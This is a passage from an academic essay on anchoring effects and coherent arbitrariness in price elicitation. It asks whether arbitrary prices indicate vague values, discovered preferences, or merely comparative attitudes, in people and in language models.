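Perhaps the student does value the keyboard, but only vaguely, and the anchor sets a point within a range she already had. Ariely and colleagues give the same range account in their 2003 paper, but they infer that people have no specific values for the products. A defender of imprecise preferences counts the range itself as the value. Many beliefs are imprecise in the same way. Someone may be sure that a friend is between 170 and 180 centimetres tall without having an exact height in mind, and she still has a belief about the friend's height.

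The reply depends on some way to tell a vague valuation from no valuation. The table gives invented prices in dollars for three people who see four different anchors. The person with a range states the price in that range nearest the anchor.

| What the person has | Anchor of 1 | Anchor of 20 | Anchor of 40 | Anchor of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact value of 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A range from 10 to 50 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
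| No valuation, copies the anchor | 1 | 20 | 40 | 400 |

Anchors of 20 and 40 cannot distinguish a vague valuation from no valuation. Only extreme anchors can, because a person who has a range of values in mind will not give one outside it.

The classroom results suggest that students had a range of acceptable prices and weren't just copying their numbers, since most students with the highest digits offered far less than their number for the ordinary wine. But this limit could also come from knowledge of market prices, because even a student who never drinks wine knows that an ordinary bottle rarely costs 90 dollars. The annoying noises are a better test because they had no market price, but the anchors in those experiments never exceeded 10 dollars, so the results don't show how high the prices would go.

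If the range reflects what a person wants, its limits should also move when the item changes, as they do for the two wines in the 2003 paper's example. The best evidence comes from people's first prices, because people have no earlier price to adjust when they set them. In Experiment 3, first prices rose far less than the duration of the noise. If these people had ranges, the ranges were either very wide or hardly sensitive to duration.

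Allowing people to answer "no preference" would provide a further test. Suppose a person with a range of 5 to 30 dollars for a wine is offered a choice between the wine and various sums of cash. She should choose the wine over 2 dollars, choose 40 dollars over the wine, and answer "no preference" for sums between 5 and 30 dollars. Someone who values the wine at exactly 20 dollars should instead choose it over 19 dollars. Someone with no valuation would have no reason to treat 2 dollars differently from 40.

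Researchers could give the same test to a language model. Wadi and Fredette used only two anchors, 15 and 95 dollars, so the prices they collected can't show whether a model's prices have a limit. An anchor of 5,000 dollars for paper towels would show this, though any limit might come from the model's knowledge of shop prices.

Early answers might also be unstable because people are still learning what they want. The economist Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, published in 1996, holds that people often respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task, but that their choices come to reflect stable preferences with practice, feedback and real stakes. The student's range would then represent how little she knows about her preferences so far. An anchor could affect her at first, but its influence should fade as she learns them.

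Plott's hypothesis predicts that groups with different anchors will converge. Ariely and colleagues claim that experience does not reduce the arbitrariness, because the gap between groups in Experiment 2 did not narrow significantly. That result suggests that repeating a task is not enough to produce convergence, but participants did not receive the kind of feedback that the hypothesis requires.

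Convergence can also have other causes. In the auction, students' bids moved towards those of their own group, which is weak evidence of what the noise was worth to them. The fading that Yoon and Fong observed is also weak evidence for Plott's view, because people were not trying out the kettles and vacuum cleaners in the meantime. A better experiment would let people use a product for weeks and then test whether those given a high anchor and those given a low one settled on the same price.

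Plott's hypothesis is hard to apply to a language model, which cannot carry experience from one context to the next. The model could gain experience within a long conversation or through further training. But if training made the prices it gives more stable, it would be hard to tell whether it had uncovered a preference or created one.

### The parity argument

According to the parity argument, a model may value things even if its prices depend on random numbers. People's prices sometimes depend on random numbers too, and people have attitudes.

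The argument is valid, but it shows only that a respondent with attitudes can still display coherent arbitrariness. The pattern is evidence for attitudes only if it is more likely in a respondent that has them than in one that lacks them.

A numerical example makes the difference clear. Suppose a skeptic gives a 20 percent chance that a certain model has attitudes about products. She thinks a system without attitudes would show the pattern 60 percent of the time, and a system with attitudes only 10 percent of the time. The model shows the pattern, and her estimate falls to 4 percent:

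(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.04

She then reads the human experiments and decides that systems with attitudes would show the pattern 60 percent of the time as well. Her estimate becomes

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.20

The parity argument removes her objection, so she is back where she started. It gives her no reason to go above 20 percent.

A system without attitudes could easily produce coherent arbitrariness, for instance by combining the number in the prompt with a typical shop price. Our confidence that people have attitudes is based on other behavior, such as eating the chocolates they buy, returning products that disappoint them and complaining about noise when nobody is asking them to price it. The parity argument provides no evidence of this kind about a model.

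It also protects only the general claim that a respondent has attitudes. A student surely has many desires, but it doesn't follow that she valued the keyboard at 56 dollars before someone asked her, or even afterwards. If the arbitrary level of a valuation is a good reason to doubt that a model has that particular attitude, it is an equally good reason to doubt that the student does.

Later replications have had mixed results, which weakens the comparison with people. If people with settled preferences usually ignore random numbers, there is some reason to doubt that a model whose prices follow those numbers closely has an attitude. The comparison best supports attributing an attitude to a model whose prices move about as much as people's do. It gives little support when a model simply repeats the anchor.

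### Preferring without pricing

If the anchor changes the values given to the items but not their order, we could attribute only comparative attitudes. The student prefers the keyboard to the trackball, but it would be false to say that she values the keyboard at 30 dollars or any other exact sum.

One rule is to attribute a preference for *x* over *y* only if *x* is valued more highly than *y* whichever irrelevant number is shown first. In the earlier notation, *v*(*x*, *a*) must be greater than *v*(*y*, *a*) for every anchor *a*. This is more workable than accepting all comparisons and rejecting all prices, because a price is itself a comparison with cash.

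The table applies this rule to the average prices of the five groups in the original class. It treats the groups as one person facing five anchors, which is only an approximation because the groups contained different students.

| Comparison | Groups in which the first option wins | Preference to attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard or trackball | 5 of 5 | Keyboard |
| Rare wine or average wine | 5 of 5 | Rare wine |
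| Chocolates or trackball | 1 of 5 | None |
| Keyboard or 10 dollars | 5 of 5 | Keyboard |
| Keyboard or 30 dollars | 2 of 5 | None |
| Keyboard or 60 dollars | 0 of 5 | 60 dollars |

The rule therefore still supports attributing a preference for the keyboard over any sum below 16.09 dollars and a preference for the money above 55.64 dollars, but no preference in between. A defender of vague valuations would reach the same conclusion.

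However, the structure of the prices contains information that would be lost if each product were described only by its own vague price. In every group, the students' average price was higher for the keyboard than for the trackball. But the keyboard's lowest average was below the trackball's highest, so someone who knew only the two ranges could not tell which product the students preferred.

Comparative attitudes also leave practical gaps, because they can help a student choose between keyboard sets but not decide whether to buy one at all. If the last number she saw sets her price, she might buy a keyboard for 50 dollars after a high number and sell it for 20 after a low one, losing 30 dollars without changing how she ranks keyboards and trackballs. A model that books hotel rooms with someone else's money would have the same problem.

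Forced choices already provide comparative attitudes of this kind for models, and the rule can cover irrelevant influences other than anchors, such as the order of the options. If we count only choices that stay the same when the order changes, we could say that GPT-4o preferred a car to 1,000 dollars and 10,000 dollars to the car. We would attribute no preference at 3,000 dollars, where its choice depended on the order. Whether these count as real preferences still depends on the standard. A revealed-preference theorist could accept them, an interpretationist would want to know what else they predict, and a realist would look for an inner state that produces them.

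A comparison that stays the same under every anchor may express a belief rather than a preference. A student who dislikes wine can still price the rare bottle higher because she believes it is better, and a model can likewise have learned that better headphones cost more. Belief is also an attitude, so orderly prices could be evidence of an attitude without being evidence of a preference. To distinguish belief from preference, a researcher could rule out resale and offer the student a choice between the rare wine and the average wine plus some small thing she is known to like. If she never gives up anything for the rare bottle, her ranking was probably a judgment about quality.
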